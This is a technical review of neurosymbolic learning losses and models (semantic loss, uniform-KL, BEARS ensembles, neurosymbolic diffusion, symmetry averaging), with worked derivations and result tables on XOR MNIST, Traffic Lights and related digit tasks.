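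On XOR MNIST, no model learned the digits reliably, whether or not it assumed independence. Under the semantic loss, the independence assumption therefore doesn't explain the success on one task or the failure on the other. It matters only when choosing a remedy, because changing the loss cannot make a model that assumes independence shortcut-aware on XOR MNIST.

The two sides still disagree. An undated abstract for a seminar by Faronius at Oxford attributes the criticism of independence to "an improper application of neurosymbolic learning", the same argument Faronius and Dos Martires made in their paper. Marconato and colleagues, including van Krieken, repeat the XOR argument in their 2026 overview and maintain that independence prevents shortcut-awareness for most programs. Neither text adds an experiment that would decide between the two positions.

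### What a program can add

The dispute is also about what independent random choices can express. Faronius and Dos Martires appeal to the principle from probabilistic programming that a probabilistic model consists of independent random choices and deterministic rules that combine them. They credit the principle to David Poole, among others, and DeepProbLog follows it.

On Traffic Lights, a rule of this kind can make the two lights dependent. For example, one random choice turns the red light on with probability 1/3. A second, independent choice comes up "yes" with probability 1/2, and the rule turns green on if red is off and the second choice is "yes". "Only red" then has probability 1/3, and "only green" and "neither" each have probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This is the uniform belief over the allowed states, which no model that treats the two lights as independent can represent.

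The program achieves this because the network no longer predicts green directly. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that fixed benchmark programs lack such additions. Faronius and Dos Martires concede that in languages with a finite vocabulary, which are not Turing-complete, independent choices and rules cannot represent every distribution unless complex numbers replace ordinary probabilities.

A model that can express the uniform belief won't necessarily learn it in training. The program above can never produce "both on", so its semantic loss on label 1 is always zero, as it is for a model conditioned on the rule. The network therefore learns nothing. If the training set contained a pair with both lights on, the program would give its label a probability of zero, and a developer would have to add another random choice.

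### Whether the labels determine the concepts

Negative examples are useful because they rule out wrong mappings from images to digits. A single network that classifies every image as 0 or 1 has only four consistent ways to do so, and we can check each against the labels.

| Mapping | Traffic Lights, both labels | Traffic Lights, label 1 only | XOR MNIST, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fits | Fits | Fits |
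| Swap 0 and 1 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fits |
| Everything is 0 | Ruled out | Fits | Ruled out |
| Everything is 1 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Missing negative examples and the XOR shortcut are thus two versions of the same problem, in which more than one mapping fits the labels.

If each light has its own network, as in the experiments by Faronius and Dos Martires, the two networks can use different mappings. When training includes both labels, still only one combination of mappings fits on Traffic Lights and two fit on XOR MNIST. When training includes only label 1, eight combinations fit on Traffic Lights, and seven of them are wrong.

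Faronius and Dos Martires acknowledge that reasoning shortcuts exist, but treat them as a separate problem from independence. van Krieken and colleagues consider the two together, because a shortcut makes uncertainty about the concepts appropriate, and an independent model usually can't express that uncertainty. Both sides agree that an independent model can learn the concepts when the labels determine them, but they disagree about tasks where the labels don't.

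*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* offers a quick test for such tasks. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the constraints allow only one mapping between network outputs and an equal number of concepts, swapping any two concepts throughout must violate at least one constraint. XOR MNIST fails this test, while Traffic Lights passes because the swap turns a pair of zeros into a pair of ones, which changes the label.

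Passing this test does not always rule out wrong mappings. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three symbols in a cycle, where the constraints specify only which symbol follows which. Swapping any two symbols breaks the order, but shifting all three by one or two places preserves it, so two wrong mappings remain.

Another of their examples, MNIST-Half, has the digits 0 to 4 and labels for only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums identify 0 and 1, but the network can get the other two right while misreading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Takemura and colleagues show that the intended mapping is the only one that fits these sums if different digits must map to different concepts, but the semantic loss doesn't impose that condition. Adding more pictures with the same four sums wouldn't impose it either, but labelling one image of a 2 would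 rule out both misreadings if the network treats all 2s alike.

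## Training towards a uniform distribution over the consistent answers

When the labels leave several answers open, a model can avoid false certainty by dividing its probability evenly among them. The semantic loss does not reward this, because it depends only on the total, S. The uniform-KL loss also depends on how the model divides S. If u is the uniform distribution over the k members of the consistent set Y and p is the model's prediction, the loss is

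KL(u||p) = (1/k) Σ log((1/k) / p_i), summed over the answers i in Y

Excluded answers have a target of 0, so their terms drop out of the sum. They still affect the loss, because any probability they receive leaves less for the acceptable answers. The loss is zero only when each acceptable answer has a probability of 1/k.

Apart from the constant −log k, this is the average of −log p_i over the acceptable answers. Training on an example with three acceptable answers is therefore the same as ordinary likelihood training on three copies of it, each with a different one of those answers as its label and a third of the weight. With one acceptable answer, uniform-KL is the ordinary negative log-likelihood, so it does not reduce the overconfidence that arises when each input has a single correct label.

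### From candidate labels to constraint distributions

The loss is much older than the dispute about independence. *Learning with Multiple Labels* (Jin and Ghahramani, 2002) used it as a baseline for partial-label learning and called it the "Naïve Model". Their own method alternates between using the current model to estimate how likely each candidate is to be the true label, which gives candidate j the target p_j/S, and retraining the model on those estimates. They added one random wrong candidate to each example in five small data sets, and their method made fewer errors than the naïve model on all five. On the iris data set, its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 18.5% for the naïve model.

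Researchers in partial-label learning now call losses that treat all candidates alike "average-based". Lv and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* that, under mild assumptions, such losses are robust if the underlying loss is bounded. Uniform-KL uses −log p_i, which is unbounded, so their guarantee does not cover it.

In *Semantic Objective Functions*, Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024) aim for a model that can produce every assignment allowed by a logical rule, whereas partial-label learning aims for the one true answer. They turn the rule into a *constraint distribution*, which gives equal probability to every assignment that satisfies the rule and none to the others. For the rule "exactly one of two statements is true", the constraint distribution is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) over the assignments "both", "only the first", "only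 the second" and "neither". They then train the model to minimise its KL divergence or its Fisher-Rao distance from this distribution.

They object to the semantic loss because every distribution that satisfies the rule minimises it, including one that always produces the same assignment. Uniform-KL has a single minimum. Van Krieken and colleagues adopted it in 2025 for another purpose, to make neurosymbolic predictors shortcut-aware. In their version, the observed label determines the rule, so the target changes with each example.

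### The usual loss plus a penalty for unevenness

Let r_i = p_i/S be the share of S that acceptable answer i receives. These shares sum to 1, and together they form the prediction restricted to Y. Substituting p_i = S r_i into the loss gives

KL(u||p) = −log S + KL(u||r)

The first term is the semantic loss. The second is a penalty for unevenness, which is zero when the shares are equal and grows without limit as any share approaches zero. Since the penalty is never negative, uniform-KL is never smaller than the semantic loss. Jin and Ghahramani derived the same bound from Jensen's inequality, which concerns averages of concave functions.

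Take the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.25 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.70 for C, where A and B are acceptable. S is 0.30, so −log S is 1.204. The shares of A and B are 5/6 and 1/6, and the penalty is

0.5 log(0.5 / 0.833) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.167) = 0.294

The total is 1.498 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If A and B each had 0.15, S would be the same and the loss would be 1.204 nats.

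### The pushes on the logits

The gradient again has the form prediction minus target, and the target is now u. One step of gradient descent with step size λ changes the logits as follows:

acceptable answer: + λ (1/k − p_j)

excluded answer: − λ p_j

Of the two terms in the loss, the semantic loss contributes p_j/S − p_j to the push on an acceptable answer, and the penalty contributes 1/k − p_j/S. The penalty raises the logit of any acceptable answer with less than an equal share, lowers the logit of any with more, and doesn't change the logits of excluded answers. The table shows the pushes in the example for a step of size 1.

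| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from −log S | +0.583 | +0.117 | −0.700 |
| Push from the penalty | −0.333 | +0.333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.250 | +0.450 | −0.700 |

B now gains more than A, and the ratio of A to B falls from 5 to about 4.1. In general, one step multiplies the ratio of acceptable answers m and n by

exp(−λ (p_m − p_n))

Under −log S, the corresponding factor was exp(λ (p_m − p_n)(1 − S)/S). Both factors depend on the lead p_m − p_n, but with opposite signs, so uniform-KL reduces the lead that the semantic loss enlarges. The uniform-KL factor also lacks (1 − S)/S, so uniform-KL keeps correcting an uneven split after the model has satisfied the label, when the semantic loss has almost no effect.

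The next table follows the example for ten steps of size 1.

| Steps | A | B | C | −log S | Penalty | Uniform-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.700 | 1.204 | 0.294 | 1.498 |
| 1 | 0.430 | 0.105 | 0.465 | 0.626 | 0.230 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.273 | 0.069 | 0.342 |
| 10 | 0.467 | 0.460 | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.000 | 0.075 |

By the third step, A's probability is above its target of 0.5, so its logit starts to fall even though C still has almost a quarter of the probability. After ten steps, the split between A and B is nearly even. The probability of C, the excluded answer, shrinks much more slowly. Once A and B are equal, the pushes are the same as under the semantic loss, and after t steps C still has a probability of about 2/(3t).

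Up to a constant, this loss is Libra without its log(1 − S) term. Zombori and colleagues describe minimising it as entropy regularisation restricted to the acceptable answers.

For softmax regression, uniform-KL is also convex in the weights, even when many examples share them. Gradient descent with a suitable step size therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum, and the random initial weights don't determine which consistent answer the model favors. The semantic loss is generally not convex in the weights. Neither loss is convex in the weights of a network with hidden layers.

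### Why the order of the arguments matters

Reversing the divergence gives a useless loss. KL(p||u) sums p_i log(p_i / u_i) over all answers, and u_i is 0 for the excluded ones, so the sum is infinite if any excluded answer has nonzero probability. A softmax never outputs exactly 0, so the loss would be infinite however good or bad the model is.

Another option is to reverse only the penalty and minimise −log S + KL(r||u). The reversed penalty is finite and equals log k minus the entropy of r, so it acts as an entropy bonus within the consistent set. However, it is weak when one consistent answer has nearly all the probability, which is when it is most needed. If one of two consistent answers has a share of 0.999, a gradient step of size 1 on the uniform-KL penalty raises the other answer's logit by 0.499, compared with only 0.007 for the reversed penalty.

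### Starting far from the target

Mendez-Lucero and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They trained a small model on the rule "exactly one of two statements is true" for 2,000 steps from each of five starting distributions, and measured the final KL divergence from the target (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The Euclidean distance in the last column is another loss whose only minimum is at the uniform distribution.

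| Approximate start | Uniform-KL | Semantic loss | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.0010 | 3.49 | 0.012 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.0005 | 4.01 | 2.75 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.0010 | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0) | 0.0008 | 0.022 | 0.0011 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.0008 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 |

The comparison favours uniform-KL because it minimises the same function used to measure error, but Mendez-Lucero and colleagues report consistent results with two other measures. Minimising the Fisher-Rao distance gave even smaller errors than uniform-KL, below 0.00002 from every starting point.

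In the last two rows, the two acceptable answers start with equal probability, so the semantic loss has no initial difference to amplify and its error is small. In the second row, one acceptable answer starts with almost all the probability. This already satisfies the rule, so the semantic loss barely changes the distribution. The error of 4.01 means that the other acceptable answer has a probability below 0.0001.

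The Euclidean distance has a unique minimum, but training with it still ended far from the target in two rows, probably because of how gradients pass through a softmax or a similar output function. The gradient for an answer's logit contains that answer's probability as a factor, so a probability near zero hardly changes. In uniform-KL, the derivative of log p_i is 1/p_i, which cancels that factor.

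### A coin toss on XOR MNIST

Uniform-KL can help only a model that is able to represent the target, or something close to it. On XOR MNIST, an independent model can't. Let a and b be its probabilities that the first and second digits are ones. If the label is 1, the acceptable pairs have probabilities (1 − a)b and a(1 − b). If the label is 0, they have (1 − a)(1 − b) and ab. The two products contain the same four factors, so for either label the loss is

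−log 2 − ½ log(a(1 − a)) − ½ log(b(1 − b))

The formula no longer contains the label, so training on it cannot teach the model anything about the label. As van Krieken and colleagues point out, the only minimum is at a = b = 0.5, whatever the images show. The model is then equally likely to predict either label.

Training with uniform-KL would ruin even a model that had already learned the task. An independent model with a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 on a pair with label 1 has a semantic loss of only 0.02. But its uniform-KL is 3.92, compared with 0.69 for the coin toss, so gradient descent would move it from nearly perfect predictions to useless ones.

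The same thing happens in a milder form with other rules. For an independent model, uniform-KL equals a constant plus a separate KL divergence for each concept. The target for each concept is the fraction of consistent answers in which that concept is on. An independent model therefore learns these fractions but not which concepts occur together. In XOR MNIST, every fraction is one half for both labels.

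This is harmless if another loss identifies the answer. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Mendez-Lucero and colleagues added several rule-based terms to an ordinary supervised loss for MNIST, using a network with ten separate sigmoid outputs and the rule "exactly one class is true". Accuracy was 98.35% with uniform-KL, 97.78% with the semantic loss and 97.60% with neither. These differences are small, but giving the semantic loss a large enough weight in the total loss reduced accuracy to below 10%, while accuracy with uniform-KL varied little as its weight changed.

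Mendez-Lucero and colleagues suspect that the number of minima is responsible, and the fractions support this. Each class is true in one of the ten allowed assignments, so uniform-KL pulls every output towards 0.1 on every image. This doesn't favour any class, and the supervised loss can still determine which output is highest. But a network can minimise the semantic loss by predicting the same class for every image.

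### Three models, two losses and two tasks

Van Krieken and colleagues compared the two losses in the experiment described earlier, running each combination of model, loss and task 20 times. The figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across runs. The results on XOR MNIST were as follows.

| Model | Loss | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 45.0 ± 51.0 | 55.0 ± 49.6 |
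| Independent | Uniform-KL | 51.5 ± 0.0 | 46.3 ± 0.0 | 28.7 ± 0.0 |
| Joint | Semantic | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 53.6 ± 15.0 | 45.0 ± 15.5 |
| Joint | Uniform-KL | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 45.6 ± 7.2 | 6.6 ± 5.8 |
| Autoregressive | Semantic | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 45.0 ± 51.0 | 55.0 ± 49.7 |
| Autoregressive | Uniform-KL | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 51.0 ± 12.6 | 10.2 ± 7.1 |

For the joint model, uniform-KL cut the concept ECE from 45.0% to 6.6% without reducing label accuracy. Given two different digits, the model assigned about 0.5 to each of the pairs (0,1) and (1,0), as a shortcut-aware model should. Its concept accuracy stayed near 50%, because no loss can recover information that the labels don't contain, but its confidence also fell to near 50%. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* reports a similar effect on another MNIST task, where uniform-KL reduced the ECE on indistinguishable digits from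 58.8% to 5.4%.

The independent model failed to learn the labels, as the formula predicts. In Traffic Lights, the labels do determine the digits for a network that processes each image separately, and the results look quite different.

| Model | Loss | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Independent | Uniform-KL | 70.6 ± 0.0 | 46.3 ± 0.0 | 30.2 ± 0.3 |
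| Joint | Semantic | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 69.3 ± 5.7 | 29.7 ± 6.1 |
| Joint | Uniform-KL | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 75.7 ± 0.0 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Autoregressive | Semantic | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Autoregressive | Uniform-KL | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.1 | 15.0 ± 1.5 |

Here uniform-KL improved only the joint model. It lowered concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8% for the autoregressive model and from 99.9% to 46.3% for the independent model.

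### Counting out the joint model's 75.7%

The joint model's concept accuracy on Traffic Lights is almost the same in every run, and we can derive it by counting. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017) lists 980 zeros and 1,135 ones in the MNIST test set, which make 1,057 pairs with one image left over. The independent model's label accuracies under uniform-KL, 70.58% and 51.47%, did not vary between runs, which suggests that it gave every pair in a task the same label. Only one division of the test pairs fits both accuracies: 311 pairs of ones, 513 mixed pairs and 233 pairs of zeros.

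For a pair with both lights on, the joint model learns the right answer, because only one combination is consistent with the label. For every other pair, it learns to give a probability of 1/3 to each of "neither", "only red" and "only green". Each light is on in only one of these three states, so the model gives each digit a 2/3 probability of being a 0, and its best guess for both digits is 0.

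| True pair | Test pairs | Best guess | Digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ones | 311 | Two ones | 622 |
| One of each | 513 | Two zeros | 513 |
| Two zeros | 233 | Two zeros | 466 |

The total is 1,601 out of 2,114 digits, or 75.7%. The model has learned to recognise pairs of ones, but for the other pairs it can't identify which light is on.

The same count explains the low ECE of 0.8%. In the pairs that obey the rule, 979 of the 1,492 digits (65.6%) are zeros, which is close to the model's confidence of 2/3. This calibration depends on how the experimenters built the data. Zeros and ones are about equally common in MNIST, so random pairing makes the three allowed states roughly equally common. If both lights were off in 90% of the pairs that obey the rule, a confidence of 2/3 would be much too low.

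### The independent model's concept scores

The independent model's concept accuracy of 46.3% equals the share of zeros in the test pairs (979 out of 2,114), which is the score a model would get by reading every digit as 0. On XOR MNIST, this fits the theory if the evaluation counts a probability of exactly 0.5 as 0. The reported ECE of 28.7% does not fit, because a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 46.3% should give an ECE of about 3.7%.

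The result on Traffic Lights is also odd. Uniform-KL's target probability that a light is a one is 1/3 in pairs with label 1, and 1 in pairs with label 0. A zero occurs only in pairs with label 1, so the network should give it a probability of 1/3. A one occurs in both kinds of pair, and its average target is about 0.69. At the minimum of the loss, an independent model would therefore read nearly every digit correctly, although with too little confidence. It would still predict label 1 for every pair, because its probability for two ones would be only 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.47. The reported label accuracy agrees with this calculation, but the concept accuracy doesn't. The label accuracies alone show that uniform-KL fails with this model, so the conclusion does not depend on the unexplained figures.

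### A specially designed autoregressive model

The autoregressive model, which predicts the left digit first and then the right digit given the left, depends on the restricted design described earlier. Its classifier has four extra inputs. One indicates that the classifier is predicting the left digit. Two others, used only for the right digit, indicate whether the left digit is 0 or 1. The fourth is the one-number summary of the left image. Because the classifier gets so little information about the left image, it can't easily memorise an answer for the whole pair.

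This design solved Traffic Lights under the semantic loss, but not under uniform-KL. The failure follows from the target. When the label is 1 and the left light is off, the right light is on in one of the two remaining states, so the target for the right digit is 0.5 whatever the image shows. When the left light is on, the target is 0.

When a pair has a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right, the model assigns probability 2/3 to the left digit being a 0, so it reads that digit correctly. It assigns probability 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3 to the right digit being a 1, so it misreads that one. By the same calculation, it reads every digit in the other pairs correctly. About a quarter of all pairs have a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right, and the model misreads one of their two digits, so concept accuracy should be about 88%, close to the reported 88.8%. The model is also underconfident about the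 digits it reads correctly, which accounts for most of the ECE of 15.0%.

More training wouldn't restore the lost accuracy. The autoregressive model can identify the digits by combining information from different pairs, but uniform-KL trains it to discard that information and assign equal probability to all consistent answers for every pair with label 1.

Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that well-designed expressive models can be shortcut-aware and also solve problems that have no shortcuts. This is true of the autoregressive architecture, but only with a different loss for each task. It reads the digits in Traffic Lights only when trained with the semantic loss, and it expresses its uncertainty in XOR MNIST only when trained with uniform-KL. No combination of model and loss in the experiment did well on both tasks. A developer who has to choose one loss must therefore know in advance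 whether the labels determine the concepts. For small programs, the developer could find this out with the check for shortcuts by Takemura and colleagues.

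## Other ways to represent several answers, and how they compare

Uniform-KL sets an even spread as the target for every training example, and it ruins models that cannot represent that target. Researchers have tried several other ways to keep a model uncertain when the labels do not determine the concepts: adding a bonus to the semantic loss, training several networks to disagree, building a model that reveals its concepts one at a time, and correcting an ordinary model's predictions after training.

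### A bonus for entropy

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues tried to counteract winner-take-all by rewarding entropy among the allowed answers. They minimised

(1 − α) × semantic loss − α × H

where α sets the weight of the bonus H. For Traffic Lights, the paper prints H as a third of the sum of the three allowed probabilities. This must be a misprint, because that quantity depends only on S and would not reward evenness at all. If each probability has a logarithm in front of it, H is minus the uniform-KL loss, up to a constant. The total loss is then, again up to a constant,

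−log S + α KL(u||r)

where r contains the shares of S that the allowed answers receive. This is the semantic loss plus a fraction α of the penalty for unevenness, and α = 1 gives uniform-KL. The corrected formula also reproduces the one probability that the appendix reports, 0.023 for the forbidden state when an independent model trains with α = 0.1.

For an independent model, we can calculate where the minimum lies. It is always symmetric between the two lights.

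| α | Neither light on | Only red on | Only green on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.719 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 |

A small bonus pushes the model towards "neither", and a large one makes it break the rule more often. No value of α produces the uniform belief, because an independent model cannot represent it.

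A joint model can represent the uniform belief, and with α = 0.1 every run ended close to it. With α = 0.01 the runs ended all over the triangle of allowed beliefs, and each roughly kept its starting ratios, as the Libra loss is designed to do. But for a joint model the uniform belief is the only minimum of the total loss, however small α is. The runs with α = 0.01 had therefore not converged, and longer training would have moved them closer to the uniform belief. The right α depends on how long training lasts, which helps explain why van Krieken and colleagues expected it to be "extremely challenging in practice" to find.

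Another version of the bonus averages the predictions over a batch of examples and rewards the entropy of that average. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that this encourages a network to use many concepts but doesn't ensure they are the right ones. The bonus also doesn't make individual predictions uncertain. On XOR MNIST, a network that confidently swaps every 0 and 1 uses all four digit pairs about equally often, so it already gets almost the full bonus.

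### An ensemble trained to disagree

An average of several independent models is not an independent model. Suppose one network classifies the digits in XOR MNIST correctly and another classifies each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0. For a pair with a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right, the first assigns probability 1 to (0,1) and the second to (1,0). Their average assigns 0.5 to each of these pairs and 0 to the forbidden pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), so it is shortcut-aware and still predicts the label with certainty.

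Networks that train separately may all settle on the same mapping, however. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, therefore train the members one after another and reward each new one for disagreeing with the rest. The first network trains as usual. Network number t then maximises

log S + γ₁ KL(p_t || p̄_t) + γ₂ H(p_t)

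where p_t is its own prediction for the concepts, p̄_t is the average prediction of all t networks, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. In the XOR example, a second network that copies the first earns nothing from the KL term, and one that swaps the digits earns log 2, about 0.69. When the labels determine a concept, disagreement about it lowers S, so the members tend to agree. The finished ensemble should then be uncertain only about the concepts that the labels leave open.

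The KL term cannot exceed log t because the new network is part of the average, and this limits how much a member can improve its objective by predicting the labels badly. The weights still matter, because the members converge on one shortcut if the weights are too small. Weights that are too large make the members disagree but predict the labels worse.

In theory, an ensemble may need as many members as there are mappings that fit the labels. Similarly, the 2024 analysis of independence showed that a mixture of independent models can represent every belief that obeys a rule only if it has at least as many components as the rule has disconnected groups of solutions. For two digits that sum to 10, that means at least nine components. In practice, Marconato and colleagues used five networks for the MNIST tasks and 20 for the driving scenes in BDD-OIA.

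The method was tested on MNIST-Half, the task with four sums and two shortcuts. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on the concepts for three neurosymbolic systems, the last of which uses fuzzy logic. In the plain ensemble, the term that rewards diversity doesn't take the logical program into account.

| System | Alone | Plain ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69% | 64% | 37% |
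| Semantic loss | 71% | 64% | 38% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70% | 69% | 36% |

BEARS clearly reduces overconfidence, but the absolute ECE figures are hard to interpret. The three systems read about 43% of the digits correctly, so a network that was fully confident about every digit would have an ECE of 57%. The reported figures near 70% probably come from a different way of counting. On BDD-OIA, the paper reports concept ECE falling from 84% to 58%, while a later paper by van Krieken and colleagues gives 39% for the same system without BEARS and 16% with it. ECE values from different papers are therefore not safe to compare, even for the same method and data set.

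Developers can also use calibrated uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues gave a network the concepts for ten red squares and then repeatedly labelled the ten objects with the highest entropy. Concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 requests with BEARS, but levelled off at around 75% without it, no better than with objects chosen at random. BEARS takes longer to train, however. For DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, a training batch took 0.073 seconds for the fifth ensemble member, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary network, and each additional member adds to the total.

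### Revealing the concepts one at a time

A single network can represent dependent concepts if it predicts them in stages. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) does this with masked diffusion. The model starts with every concept hidden. At each step, the network takes the image and the concepts revealed so far as input, predicts the hidden concepts independently of one another, and reveals some of them by sampling from its predictions.

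On XOR MNIST with two different digits, a shortcut-aware model would at first give each digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. If it then draws a 0 for the left digit, it can predict with certainty that the right digit is a 1, and if it draws a 1, that the right digit is a 0. Over many draws, (0,1) and (1,0) each appear half the time, and the forbidden pairs never appear. Each step treats the digits as independent, so the model can use neurosymbolic systems' efficient methods for independent concepts, but the digits don't have to be independent in the final distribution.

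Training is harder because nobody has labelled the concepts. For each example, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a combination of concepts that fits the label. An exact draw is often too expensive, so the method can draw several combinations and favour those whose output is closest to the label.
2. Hide a random selection of these concepts.
3. Update the network with a loss that has three terms. One rewards it for recovering the hidden concepts, one for predicting the label from the concepts that remain visible, and one for keeping high entropy among the concepts.

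To predict a label, the model draws many combinations, runs the program on each, and takes the most frequent output.

The entropy term is very important. Van Krieken and colleagues tried two approximations of it. The unconditional version rewards entropy over all combinations, and the conditional version only over combinations that fit the label. The table compares both versions with DeepProbLog, alone and with BEARS, using averages over ten runs. MNIST-Even-Odd is another set of digit sums, with 49 shortcuts that together affect every digit.

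| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion, unconditional | Diffusion, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, label accuracy | 98.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MNIST-Half, concept accuracy | 42.8% | 43.3% | 79.4% | 71.2% |
| MNIST-Half, concept ECE | 69.4% | 36.8% | 37.9% | 4.6% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, label accuracy | 70.8% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20.3% |
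| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept ECE | 81.0% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 2.6% |

On MNIST-Half, diffusion with the unconditional bonus is no better calibrated than BEARS. Restricting the bonus to the consistent set cuts its ECE from 37.9% to 4.6%. So although diffusion models can represent the right uncertainty, they still need a loss that rewards it, as joint models do.

The high concept accuracy on MNIST-Half is more surprising, because the labels fit three mappings equally well and so can't explain why the model learned the correct one. The cause must be something else, such as the design of the network or the entropy term, and a developer could not count on the same result in another task.

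The advantage disappears on BDD-OIA, which has real photographs. Diffusion had a concept ECE of 18.9%, against 16.0% for BEARS, and the two scored about the same on labels and concepts. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues states that diffusion matches or improves on the calibration of BEARS, which slightly overstates diffusion's results on this data set.

Diffusion also works on problems with very many combinations. In one task, the network estimates the cost of crossing each cell of a map, and a standard algorithm then finds the lowest-cost path. With 30 × 30 cells and five possible costs, there are 5⁹⁰⁰ combinations. Diffusion found the right path for 97.4% of the maps, compared with 80.9% for the best method that predicts the same five costs independently and 93.7% for one that predicts a continuous cost. On sums of two 15-digit numbers, a task without shortcuts, it reached 77.3%,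 about the same as the best comparable independent method (76.8%). The added expressiveness did not reduce accuracy on this task, which didn't require it. However, the sampling method relies on outputs that divide into separate parts, such as the digits of a sum or the cells of a path. Otherwise, a random draw may almost never fit the label, and the network gets no useful gradient.

### Averaging over relabellings

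*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* proposes a much simpler correction. A developer trains one model as usual, lists the relabellings of the concepts that leave every label unchanged, applies each one to the model's prediction, and averages the results.

The paper's main example uses single MNIST digits from 0 to 5. The program gives the digit 0 the label 0, the digits 1 and 2 the label 1, and the digits 3, 4 and 5 the label 2. Swapping 1 and 2 changes no label, and neither does rearranging 3, 4 and 5. This gives 2 × 6 = 12 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. In mathematics, such a collection is a symmetry group. If G is the group and g is one of its relabellings, the corrected prediction is

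p̄(c) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹c), summed over all g in G

Here is an invented prediction for an image of a 4.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After averaging | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.323 |

The three labels have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 both before and after averaging. In general, averaging leaves every label's probability unchanged. For any label, let Y be its consistent set and S the sum of the probabilities in Y. Each relabelling only rearranges the members of Y within Y, so every relabelled prediction gives Y the same total S, and so does their average. Label accuracy therefore can't change either.

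The correction also works for independent models. Suppose that such a model, trained with the semantic loss on XOR MNIST, gives the left digit a 0.02 probability of being a 1 and the right digit 0.98. It then assigns 0.9604 to (0,1), 0.0004 to (1,0), and 0.0196 to each forbidden pair. Averaging this model with a version that swaps 0 and 1 gives (0,1) and (1,0) 0.4804 each and leaves each forbidden pair at 0.0196. An average of two independent models can represent this distribution, though no single one can. Uniform-KL fails here because it trains the network itself to spread probability across the answers while the network is still learning the label.

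Averaging can only undo relabellings that are reversible. The shortcuts in MNIST-Half are not, because each maps two digits to the same concept. The only rearrangement of its five digits that preserves all four sums is the one that changes nothing, so averaging over rearrangements would leave an overconfident network unchanged. BEARS and diffusion do reduce overconfidence on this task.

A developer also has to decide what a relabelling may rearrange, such as individual digits or whole pairs. In Traffic Lights, the only rearrangement of the digits 0 and 1 that preserves the labels is the one that leaves both in place, so averaging does not change an independent model's correct predictions. But six rearrangements of the pairs preserve the labels, because the three allowed pairs are interchangeable. Averaging over those six would erase what the network has learned about the individual digits.

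### Six digits and three labels

The same paper compares averaging with the alternatives on the task with six digits. The labels are enough to learn what a 0 looks like, but not to tell 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another. The table lists digits 1 to 5 as confusable. Results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, except that ensemble results are averages over four groups of five networks. Epochs are passes through the training data, totaled across all members of an ensemble.

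| Method | Epochs | Label accuracy | ECE on 0 | ECE on confusable digits | Entropy on confusable digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 58.8% | 0.05 |
| Averaging | 4 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.94 |
| Uniform-KL | 4 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0.94 |
| Diffusion | 4 | 99.3% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.96 |
| Diffusion, longer training | 40 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.93 |
| Ensemble, best setting | 20 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% | 0.91 |
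| Ensemble, stronger push to disagree | 20 | 67.8% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 1.65 |

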